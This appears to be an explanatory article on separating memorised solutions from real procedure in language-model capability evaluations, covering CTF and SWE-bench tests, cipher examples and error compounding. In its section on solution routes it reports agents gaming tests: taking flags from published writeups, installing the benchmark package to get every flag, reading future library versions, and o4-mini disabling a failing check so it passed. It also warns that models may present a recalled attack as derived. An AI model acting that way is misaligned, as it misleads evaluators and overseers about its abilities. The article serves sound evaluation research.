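# Memorisation versus transferable procedure in language model capability evaluations

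## What is a capability evaluation, and where does a published solution come in?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score each attempt and report the share that succeeded. This report concerns language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text themselves, including computer code and commands. Developers, governments and independent researchers use the scores to compare models, track progress and assess how dangerous the models are. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists a software repair test among the evaluations the company uses to track how far its models can act on their own. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from September 2026, reports a series of hacking evaluations.

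Many of these tests reuse problems that people have already solved in public. A model may pass because it remembers a solution from its training data, or because it can carry out a method that would work just as well on a problem nobody has written about. The difference matters a great deal for predicting how the model will do on the next problem, but a single score does not distinguish the two.

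### How a solution gets into a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. Most of the data is used in pretraining, when the model predicts each next piece of text from what came before and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and takes weeks or months. Those examples can include anything on a public web page, such as the solution to a puzzle or the fix for a bug.

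Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a reward or penalty for each attempt adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. In mathematics and programming, a program can assign the rewards because it can check the answers.

The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. Evaluators rely on it because a model cannot have memorised a solution that appeared after that date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for example, gives June 2026 as the cutoff and September 1, 2026 as the release date. That model might have memorised a solution posted in May 2026, but it could only have seen one posted in October by finding it during the test.

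July and August are less clear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a 2025 paper on testing models' predictions, warns that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while data collected later from users adds some newer information. It treats the release date as the safer limit. Measured cutoffs also do not always match the stated ones. Claude Sonnet 4's developer gave its cutoff as January 2025, and the model itself gave April 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates cutoffs from outside, found breaks in the model's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024.

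### Questions, agent tasks and graders

The simplest evaluation is a list of questions with an answer key. The model answers each question, and a program compares its answers with the key. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU and GPQA work this way.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, issuing a command, reading the result and then choosing the next command. An agent task gives the model a goal and an environment for its commands to act on, such as a server or a folder of code. The software around the model, called its scaffold, passes commands and results back and forth and supplies tools, instructions and a budget. The trajectory is the full record of commands, results and written reasoning. Grading is usually based on the final state of the environment. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and it is graded on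 whether the reservation exists in the database.

In hacking tests, the grader is typically a program that compares a submitted string with the correct one. In software repair, the grader runs unit tests that are hidden from the agent. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Both graders check what the agent submits without examining its trajectory.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often allow several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

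pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%, because pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, used pass@10 on 40 hacking challenges and reported a score of 25%, or ten challenges solved. Pass@10 is useful for testing whether a model can do a task at all, but it also gives full credit if the model hits on a published answer in a single attempt.

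### Capture-the-flag challenges and their writeups

Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions are computer security contests. Organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a program, an encrypted file or a deliberately vulnerable server, and teams earn points by submitting it. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found 192 online competitions on one public listing for January to August 2025. After a competition, players and organisers post writeups explaining how they solved particular challenges. A writeup usually explains the key steps, and some include the flag.

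Old challenges make convenient tests because someone has already designed them and checking a flag takes one comparison. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set, has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. The fastest human team took two minutes to solve the easiest and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues) has 200 challenges from New York University's yearly competitions and keeps the true flags where the model cannot see them. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a private suite of 71 challenges.

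Shao and colleagues argue that such tasks require procedural knowledge and so test a model more robustly than multiple-choice exams do. This is persuasive for a new challenge, because the agent has no options to choose from and must extract the flag from a working system. But when a challenge dates from 2019 and has writeups online, a model can also remember the flag, much as it can remember the answer to an exam question.

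Using recent challenges helps for a while. Zhang and colleagues drew Cybench from competitions held from 2022 to 2024, and nearly half of its challenges came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8, so all of Cybench, and any writeup posted soon after the competitions, predates that cutoff.

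A high CTF score can still reflect real ability. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, a July 2026 review of how agents have changed the contests, identifies kinds of challenge that leading agents now solve reliably in live competition, before writeups normally appear.

### Software repair and the gold patch

The second setting is repairing real software. Much open-source code is hosted on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss programs. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the program.

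In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into a test. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The human fix is the reference solution, called the gold patch. On average, it changes about 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000.

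Grading uses two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Tests in the second pass both before and after the patch, and are included to catch edits that break something else. An agent's edit must pass both groups, but it need not resemble the gold patch. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released with the benchmark's creators in 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks that passed screening by professional developers. In the first experiments, the best model resolved 1.96% of the original tasks. Scores have since risen far higher, and Anthropic describes an increase from 40% to over 80% on the Verified subset within a year.

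Unlike a CTF challenge, which may have no writeup, every SWE-bench task has a public solution, because it is built from a fix that somebody has already merged. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that models pretrained on internet text had probably been trained on the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested continually adding issues newer than a model's training data to address this. They also found little difference for most models between tasks from before and after 2023, but success rates were under 5%, so memorisation could not have inflated them by much.

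### One correct flag, several routes

One of the Cybench challenges, MOTP, comes from a Hong Kong competition. A server runs a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of the page's source code and can reach the server over a network. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the server holds the real one. The agent scores 1 if it submits the real flag and 0 otherwise.

In the intended solution, an agent reads the source code, notices the weaknesses that the designers planted, and uses them to build and run an attack that makes the server return the flag. Each step leaves evidence in the trajectory.

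If whoever installed the challenge had left the real flag in the local files, an agent looking through the folder would find it and submit it without attacking anything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, discovered a similar mistake in its own copy of Cybench, where agents had found a solution string in a configuration file. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, point out that a command for displaying the readable text inside a program can be ordinary analysis in one challenge and reveal the flag in another.

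A model that recalls a flag from training can submit it without using the challenge's files or server. In one run that Milner and colleagues examined, an agent built on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and extract the flag from it. Every download attempt failed, and the agent never ran the program. It then described the challenge as well-known and produced the correct flag.

Lookup also means taking the answer from something already published, but during the test. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target of a Cybench challenge, so it went to the organisers' public repository and read the writeup, which contained the flag. The writeup also gave the whole intended procedure, but the agent carried out none of it on the target. Lee and colleagues caught an agent installing the benchmark's own software package, which gave it direct access to every flag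 in the set.

A training cutoff does not stop an agent with internet access from looking up a solution, because the agent can fetch a page written yesterday. CAISI calls answers found during a test "solution contamination", although elsewhere "contamination" normally refers to training data. Not every search is suspect. Lee and colleagues observe that human players routinely search for techniques and related cases, and their agent did the same. They count it as cheating when the agent relies on an earlier writeup instead of solving the challenge directly.

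A model could guess a flag, since many flags are readable phrases that hint at the challenge's theme, but this rarely works. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench records tried guessing on at least one task, and none succeeded. Milner and colleagues found one lucky guess among 1,056 recovered flags.

An agent can also find the flag legitimately without a visible attack, by working it out in its written reasoning. For instance, it may follow a short program's logic to its result without running it. Milner and colleagues had human reviewers check such cases and call them derived. Scores alone don't show how a model got the flag. In two challenges in their data, all six models recovered the flag and none executed the intended attack. The flag was exposed in one challenge and every model derived it in the other, but a table of results shows six solves out of six for both.

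Software repair has similar routes. An agent can diagnose the bug and write a fix, or reproduce the gold patch from memory. It can also look up the fix online, and CAISI found OpenAI's o3 reading newer releases of the library it was supposed to repair. Sometimes the fix is already in the environment. NIST notes that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching the project's stored history for its future state. An agent can also pass without any solution. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check that had been failing, so the unit tests passed and the grader recorded the issue as resolved. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, class this as gaming the grader.

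Telling the routes apart requires reading the trajectories, which the AI Security Institute increasingly does in addition to reporting pass rates. Milner and colleagues tried to detect unsupported flags from only the command that first produced each one, but their detector marked nearly the same share of both kinds: 28.2% of the flags that a real attack had produced and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. Reading the whole trajectory is a much better way to establish where a flag came from, and by that method roughly three quarters of the flags came from an executed attack.

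Memorisation is harder to detect when an agent remembers the key steps of a challenge but not the flag. The agent still goes to the server, runs the attack and receives the flag from the target, and its commands can be identical to those of an agent that worked out the attack itself.

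## How does remembering a solution differ from having a procedure?

A model may know only the final answer from a published solution, or it may know the steps that lead to that answer, some of which also work on other tasks. A very simple cipher is enough to separate these cases.

### From a remembered answer to a working method

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. That number is the key. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) gives the example of a key of 3, which turns CAT into FDW. The cipher is weak because, with 26 letters, only 25 shifts change the text, and anyone can try them all.

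Suppose an evaluation asks for the meaning of FDW, and a writeup of the puzzle is online. A model may have stored only the answer from the writeup, that FDW stands for CAT. It can then output CAT without decoding anything, which is verbatim recall. If the evaluator changes the message to GRJ, which is DOG under the same key, the model has no stored answer to output.

A model that recalls the task's main steps, including the key of 3, shifts each letter back three places and correctly decodes GRJ as DOG. But with a key of 7, DOG becomes KVN, and shifting KVN back three places gives HSK.

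The general method for breaking a Caesar cipher is to try all 25 keys and keep whichever result is readable. A model can recall this method and describe it correctly in a written exam without being able to carry it out. Decoding takes a lot of counting backwards through the alphabet, and a single mistake makes a word wrong.

Application means carrying out the method on a case the model has not seen. A key of 7 decodes KVN to DOG. None of the other 24 keys produces an everyday English word, only strings like JUM and ITL.

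The hardest case is combining methods in an unfamiliar environment. For example, a server might send a new encrypted word every ten seconds, each with a different key, and let in anyone who returns the decoded word in time. The agent doesn't know what kind of cipher the server uses, so it has to work that out from samples, write a program that tries the keys and checks the results against a dictionary, and connect the program to the server. Writeups may cover each step separately, but none covers the whole task.

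| What the model has | FDW (published) | GRJ (same key) | KVN (new key) | The server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| The key steps of this puzzle | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| The general method, in words only | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| The method and the ability to apply it | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| The ability to combine it with other methods | pass | pass | pass | pass |

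Solution recall includes remembering an answer or a key step, since both are specific to one task. A procedure works across tasks, but a model only earns points for knowing it if it can also apply it. The model that can only describe the method scores lowest, although it knows more about ciphers than a model that has memorised CAT as the answer to FDW. Four of these five models would get full marks on an evaluation that contained only FDW.

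Attacks on real ciphers divide in much the same way. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave models the source code of real encryption schemes and asked them to break each one. One target was FEAL-4, a standard textbook example for differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from how the encrypted versions differ. Claude Mythos 5 named the exact difference to exploit before it wrote any code, so it was recalling the key steps for this cipher. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never mentioned the published attack. They applied a general method instead, translating the cipher into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver, and using a few dozen chosen messages to solve for the key. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled the published attack as readily as Mythos 5 did, but then decided to use the solver.

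Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, broke nine of the 49 schemes that have known practical attacks. In its failed attempts, it repeatedly identified the right attack and the exact weakness but could not write working code.

### Defining the difference by results

Evaluators usually see a model's output and not what it has stored, so one option is to define the difference by results alone. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, define memorisation as accurate performance on tasks from the same distribution as the training data. Generalisation is accurate performance on tasks from a different distribution. They compare the two with a ratio:

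R_gen = average performance on unfamiliar tasks ÷ average performance on familiar tasks

If performance is a pass rate, a ratio near 1 means the model does about as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. A model that passes 90% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones has a ratio of 0.56. The ratio is meaningless if the model does no better than chance on the familiar tasks, because it has no skill to carry over.

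Comparing a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks depends on sorting the tasks correctly. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so Pleiss and colleagues had to estimate familiarity. They counted a chess position as familiar if it had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games, and they made unfamiliar positions by placing pieces at random. Every model they tested did worse on the random positions, but those may also be harder, since the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate novelty from difficulty.

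Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use a difference instead of a ratio. They define "memorisation advantage" as the gap between a model's performance on an input it saw in training and on a similar input it did not. To estimate this gap, they make a series of small changes to a programming question, each too slight to affect a person's answer, and record the largest drop in performance between consecutive versions.

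These two measures can rank models differently. A fall from 90% to 50% and a fall from 18% to 10% both give a ratio of 0.56, but the differences are 40 points and 8 points. The measures also count different things as remembering. A model that remembers the key steps of the FDW puzzle would still answer correctly after a few small changes to the question's wording, so it would show little memorisation advantage, but it would fail when the key changed. Djiré and colleagues also point out that a large drop may instead mean the model doesn't know enough to handle the altered question.

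### One score, several possible models

Take an evaluation with 100 tasks, 40 of which have public solutions. Model A passes those 40 tasks 90% of the time and the other 60 tasks 50% of the time. Its expected score is

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 50% = 36% + 30% = 66%

Model B recalls no solutions and has a 66% chance of passing each task, so it also scores 66%. If both models then attempt 100 new tasks of similar difficulty that nobody has written about, Model A should pass about 50 and Model B about 66.

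Many other models would get the same score. If a is the pass rate on tasks with public solutions and b is the pass rate on the rest, a score of 66% means only that 0.4a + 0.6b = 66%. A model that passes every public task needs to pass only 43% of the others. Assuming that public solutions never make a model worse, its pass rate on new tasks could be anywhere from 43% to 66%.

Reporting the two groups separately would expose the difference between A and B, but it would not show whether recall caused a model's higher score on the public tasks. Model C recalls nothing but finds the 40 public tasks easier, so it passes 90% of them and 50% of the rest, just like Model A. On new tasks with the same mix of easy and hard, Model C should still score 66%. Public tasks may well be easier in practice, because people are more likely to publish solutions to puzzles they managed to solve. An evaluator therefore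 needs to know which tasks have public solutions and compare tasks of equal difficulty.

### Defining the difference by mechanism

The alternative is to define recall and procedure by whether the model internally retrieves a stored solution or computes a new one. This is closer to what people usually mean by remembering, but the two definitions can give different counts of recalled solutions even when all the facts are known.

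Suppose Model A would pass half of the public tasks without remembering their solutions, and that whether it remembers a solution is unrelated to whether it could solve the task. If it remembers a share r of the solutions and always passes those tasks, its pass rate on the public tasks is r + (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.9, so r is 0.8. Model A therefore remembers the solutions to 32 of the 40 public tasks. Recall produces those 32 of its 66 passes, nearly half, but adds only 16 to the total, because Model A could have solved the other 16 anyway. The 16 added passes predict the fall from 66 to 50 on new tasks.

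It is also hard to observe whether a model remembered an attack or derived it. The written reasoning in a trajectory helps when the model names the attack it remembers, but models do not always do this. While working on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. Fluri and colleagues forbade agents from searching for the target or published attacks on it, and they warn that such instructions may lead agents to present a remembered attack as their own derivation. They conclude that trajectories cannot fully separate remembered attacks from derived ones.

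Sometimes the pattern of scores provides better evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on shift ciphers with every key from 1 to 25. The prompt gave the key, so the model only had to apply it. Different mechanisms should produce different patterns:

- A model that follows the rule exactly should score 100% with every key.
- A model that follows the rule but makes occasional slips should do worse as the number of steps grows. The hardest key is 13, because for larger keys it is quicker to count forwards.
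- A model that relies on memory should do best with a key of 13, because that is by far the most common one on the web, where people use it to hide spoilers.
- A model that leans towards likely text should do better when the answer is a common word than when it is a nonsense string.

When GPT-4 worked letter by letter, its average accuracy was 32%, and its scores showed signs of slips, memory and a preference for likely text. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps rose, but jumped at 13 steps. It also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer text was. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the required arithmetic. The study covers a single task and models that are now old, but it is good evidence that recall and procedure can both contribute to the same answer. There may therefore be no clear way to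 attribute a particular pass to one or the other.

Some mechanisms are hard to classify as either remembering or following a procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons in the network make results more likely if they fall in a certain range or match a certain pattern of digits. Such a model can get unfamiliar sums right because enough of these rough rules point to the same number. It hasn't looked up the answer, but it isn't using the method taught in school either. Judged by its results, it has a procedure wherever the rules work, and an evaluator would need to test unusual numbers to find where they fail.

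Even word-for-word reproduction is an unreliable sign of retrieval. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examined passages that models reproduced exactly from their training data. Some were predictable sequences, such as a numbered list whose entries all follow one rule. A model that has learned the rule can continue such a list perfectly without having seen it. The same is true of a flag or a line of code that follows an obvious pattern.

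The definition based on results is more useful for predicting scores on new tasks because it concerns those scores directly. Evidence about mechanism still helps when evaluators cannot build a fair set of new tasks or want to know why a score fell.

### Is a procedure just more stored knowledge?

A serious objection to this distinction is that models learn procedures from documents too. Any introduction to ciphers describes trying every key, and GPT-5.5 presumably learned to use the Z3 solver from manuals and other people's code. Some researchers go further and describe language models as "approximate retrieval". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) summarises this view as holding that some outputs are weighted combinations of similar training documents. On this view, a model that applies a method is also remembering,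 but from more sources.

The AI researcher François Chollet accepts much of this and concludes that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treats intelligence as a process and skill as its output. Developers can give a system skill at a task through enough training data or built-in knowledge. In the extreme case, a lookup table could play a game well if it held a good reply to every situation. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, uses the same definition.

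Chollet's measure is stricter than the generalisation ratio. Suppose two models start with the same built-in knowledge and both pass 66% of familiar hacking challenges and 66% of unfamiliar ones, but one trained on a thousand writeups and the other on a million. Both have a ratio of 1, but by Chollet's definition the model that needed only a thousand is more intelligent. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but agrees that efficiency is one sign of it. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can break into the next server doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the amount of training a skill took doesn't change what the model can do with it now.

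The objection is right that the difference is one of degree, but it still affects results. A model can learn either "the key is 3" or "try every key" from a document. It will decrypt KVN if it has learned the second and can apply it, but not if it has learned only the first.

Fluri and colleagues came close to testing this on a real scheme. In May 2026, cryptographers published an efficient attack on AIMer, a digital signature scheme. The models had probably not seen it, since every training cutoff their developers had disclosed was in January 2026 or earlier. The models had to recover a secret from a set of equations. Each query supplied more equations, so the task became harder as fewer queries were allowed. Four of six models recovered the secret in at least one of the easier versions, using elementary algebra. Two of the four also cancelled the secret out of pairs of equations, a trick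 that is not in the published attack. All six failed on the two hardest versions, which the elementary methods cannot solve, and none reconstructed the published attack at any level. The models could therefore solve part of a new problem with general methods they had already learned. Remembered information could also hinder them. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled textbook estimates of how much computation such attacks need and gave up on an approach that worked for Claude Opus 4.8.

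Experiments can measure how widely a learned method applies. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on worked answers to half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, using either the original questions or rewritten versions of them. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not trained on, but it did not rise on a different benchmark of a similar kind. They call this pattern "shallow generalisation". The evidence from the second benchmark is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it and may have been unable to show any improvement. Still, the result shows a problem for any measure based on unfamiliar tasks. If an evaluator had used the other half of MuSR as the unfamiliar set, the gain would have looked like complete generalisation.

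## Can carrying out a process be measured separately from knowledge?

A model that can describe how to break a cipher but makes mistakes when it tries fails the same tasks as a model that has never heard of the method. Evaluators have two main ways to tell such models apart. They can set a knowledge exam and a practical test in the same subject and compare the scores, or they can give the model the method, so that ignorance of the method can no longer cause it to fail.

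### An exam and a practical test

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, an exam on the techniques that capture-the-flag players use. The researchers downloaded more than 10,000 writeups and kept 1,084 detailed ones. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each, and a DeepSeek model removed any that did not match the writeup. The final set has 1,996 multiple-choice questions and an open-ended version of each, 3,992 in all.

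One question describes a server on which an attacker can run commands but sees only whether each one succeeded. The attacker wants to know whether a folder holds files whose names begin with "f". The multiple-choice version offers four commands, one of which counts the matching files and checks the count against a guess. The open version offers no commands, and an answer is correct only if it would work without changes.

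Five models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 79% and 88% with the answer options, and between 30% and 52% without them. GPT-4o dropped from 88% to 51%. Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. If GPT-4o guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it would still need to know 84% of the answers to score 88% (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.88). Five student players answered a sample of the questions and scored 63% with the options and 33% without them.

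Ji and colleagues conclude that models know the techniques but struggle to match them to a situation. The scores support this conclusion but don't measure execution, because the model never runs the command it chooses. The questions also come from public writeups, so a model could answer some of them by remembering the challenge.

Their agent experiments come closer to measuring execution. They ran GPT-4 Turbo on 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, and varied the tools and hints in the scaffold. The better tools included an interactive command line and an improved decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. The hints came from a database of techniques taken from writeups.

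| Scaffold | Found the right approach | Captured the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 39 |
| With better tools | 76 | 59 |
| With hints | 69 | 61 |
| With both | 82 | 73 |

Better tools alone added 20 flags, without changing the model's knowledge. They also helped the agent find the right approach, presumably because a program is hard to diagnose if the agent cannot read it. With the original scaffold, most failures came before the agent had a sound plan. It never found the right approach in 52 challenges, and found it but missed the flag in only nine. Even when the agent has a sound plan, the scaffold may cause it to fail. In logs from earlier experiments, Ji and colleagues found agents that could not install the software libraries their scripts needed.

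CAIBench puts the same models through both kinds of test. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined existing and new security tests with more than 10,000 items altogether. They summarise the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution, but their detailed scores are less tidy. GPT-5 got 61% on one of the knowledge tests and 60% on the cyber ranges, which are simulated networks to break into. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on Cybench at 46%, has no knowledge scores at all. Four models have both kinds of score:

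| Model | CyberMetric (exam) | SecEval (exam) | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% | not reported |

The two alias models come from Alias Robotics, the company behind the benchmark, which is a reason for caution about how they rank against the others but matters less for comparing them with each other. alias0 beat alias1 on SecEval but solved fewer than half as many Cybench challenges. All four models scored within two points of each other on the CyberMetric exam, while their Cybench scores ranged from 10% to 31%, so CyberMetric is of little use for predicting which of them will break into a server.

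The drop from exam to challenge within a single model is weaker evidence, because a large drop does not by itself show that a model is bad at execution. Suppose a challenge requires ten facts, and a model has an independent 89% chance of knowing each one. It would know all ten 0.89^10 = 31% of the time, so it would pass only 31% of such challenges even if it made no mistakes in execution. alias1 happens to have scored 89% on the exam and 31% on the challenges. Nobody has counted the facts a Cybench challenge requires, so ten is only an assumption. The same calculation predicts 28% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 10%, so it cannot explain that model's result. Recall may also have raised the Cybench scores.

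CAIBench also includes contests in which two agents attack each other's servers and defend their own. GPT-5 beat alias1 on four of ten machines, lost on two and tied on four. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues treat win rates of 20% to 40% as a sign of weak execution. But a win rate depends on the opponent, and two flawless agents might tie every time.

### Giving the model the procedure

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of disks: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to the target, then move the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. With n disks, this takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255.

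In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then checked the list with a simulator. A single illegal move meant failure. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing at around eight or nine disks. When the researchers put the procedure in the prompt as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

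Critics replied that the test had measured other things. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. At that rate, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the 64,000 limit. Full answers for the largest stacks would therefore not fit, but eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen also suggests that models stop early by choice, and cites one that wrote it was stopping to keep the answer short. This does not fit the eight-disk failures well, because a model that had merely stopped would have left a correct but unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

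In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reduced the output problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

The study was also rightly criticised for marking models wrong when they failed to solve impossible versions of River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and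 colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable cases and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They point out that their models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair version takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always got it right. This shows that the models knew the procedure and could express it exactly. A computer then makes the moves, so the result is compatible with Apple's finding that models make mistakes when they execute the steps themselves. For an agent that can run code, writing the program may be all that the task requires.

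### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

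H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors do not cluster and that the model never corrects them. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99.5%, and completes 100 steps 61% of the time. Agents working on a server can often do this because a failed command usually returns an error message, but a model writing out a list of Hanoi moves gets no such feedback. Accuracy can also decline during a run. If it is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the next 50, the success rate is 22%.

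Clustering of errors can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model never errs on nine tasks out of ten, and on the tenth gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on carrying out written lists of arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. It would have fallen below 0.1% if errors were independent and equally likely for every model. But the average combines models that fail at almost any length with models that do much better, and some failures occur once per run instead of once per step, as when a model gives no answer. Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to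 seven steps earlier.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a simpler task. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model is therefore given both the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the words. Most of the models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without written working, fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15.

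To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers in the model's context. Even when all of those answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Inserting wrong answers made accuracy worse, including for much larger models. The researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run because it starts only after the first error. It matters when the agent could otherwise have recovered. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not show the effect.

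Written reasoning also allowed much longer runs. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 9,800 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task requires only lookup and addition, so the figures don't show how long a current agent can work on a server.

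### Manuals and skill documents

Workplace procedures are usually less exact than a list of sums. Some agents can now open "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without the relevant skills. It excluded skills that gave away a task's solution. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with the OpenHands scaffold, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%.

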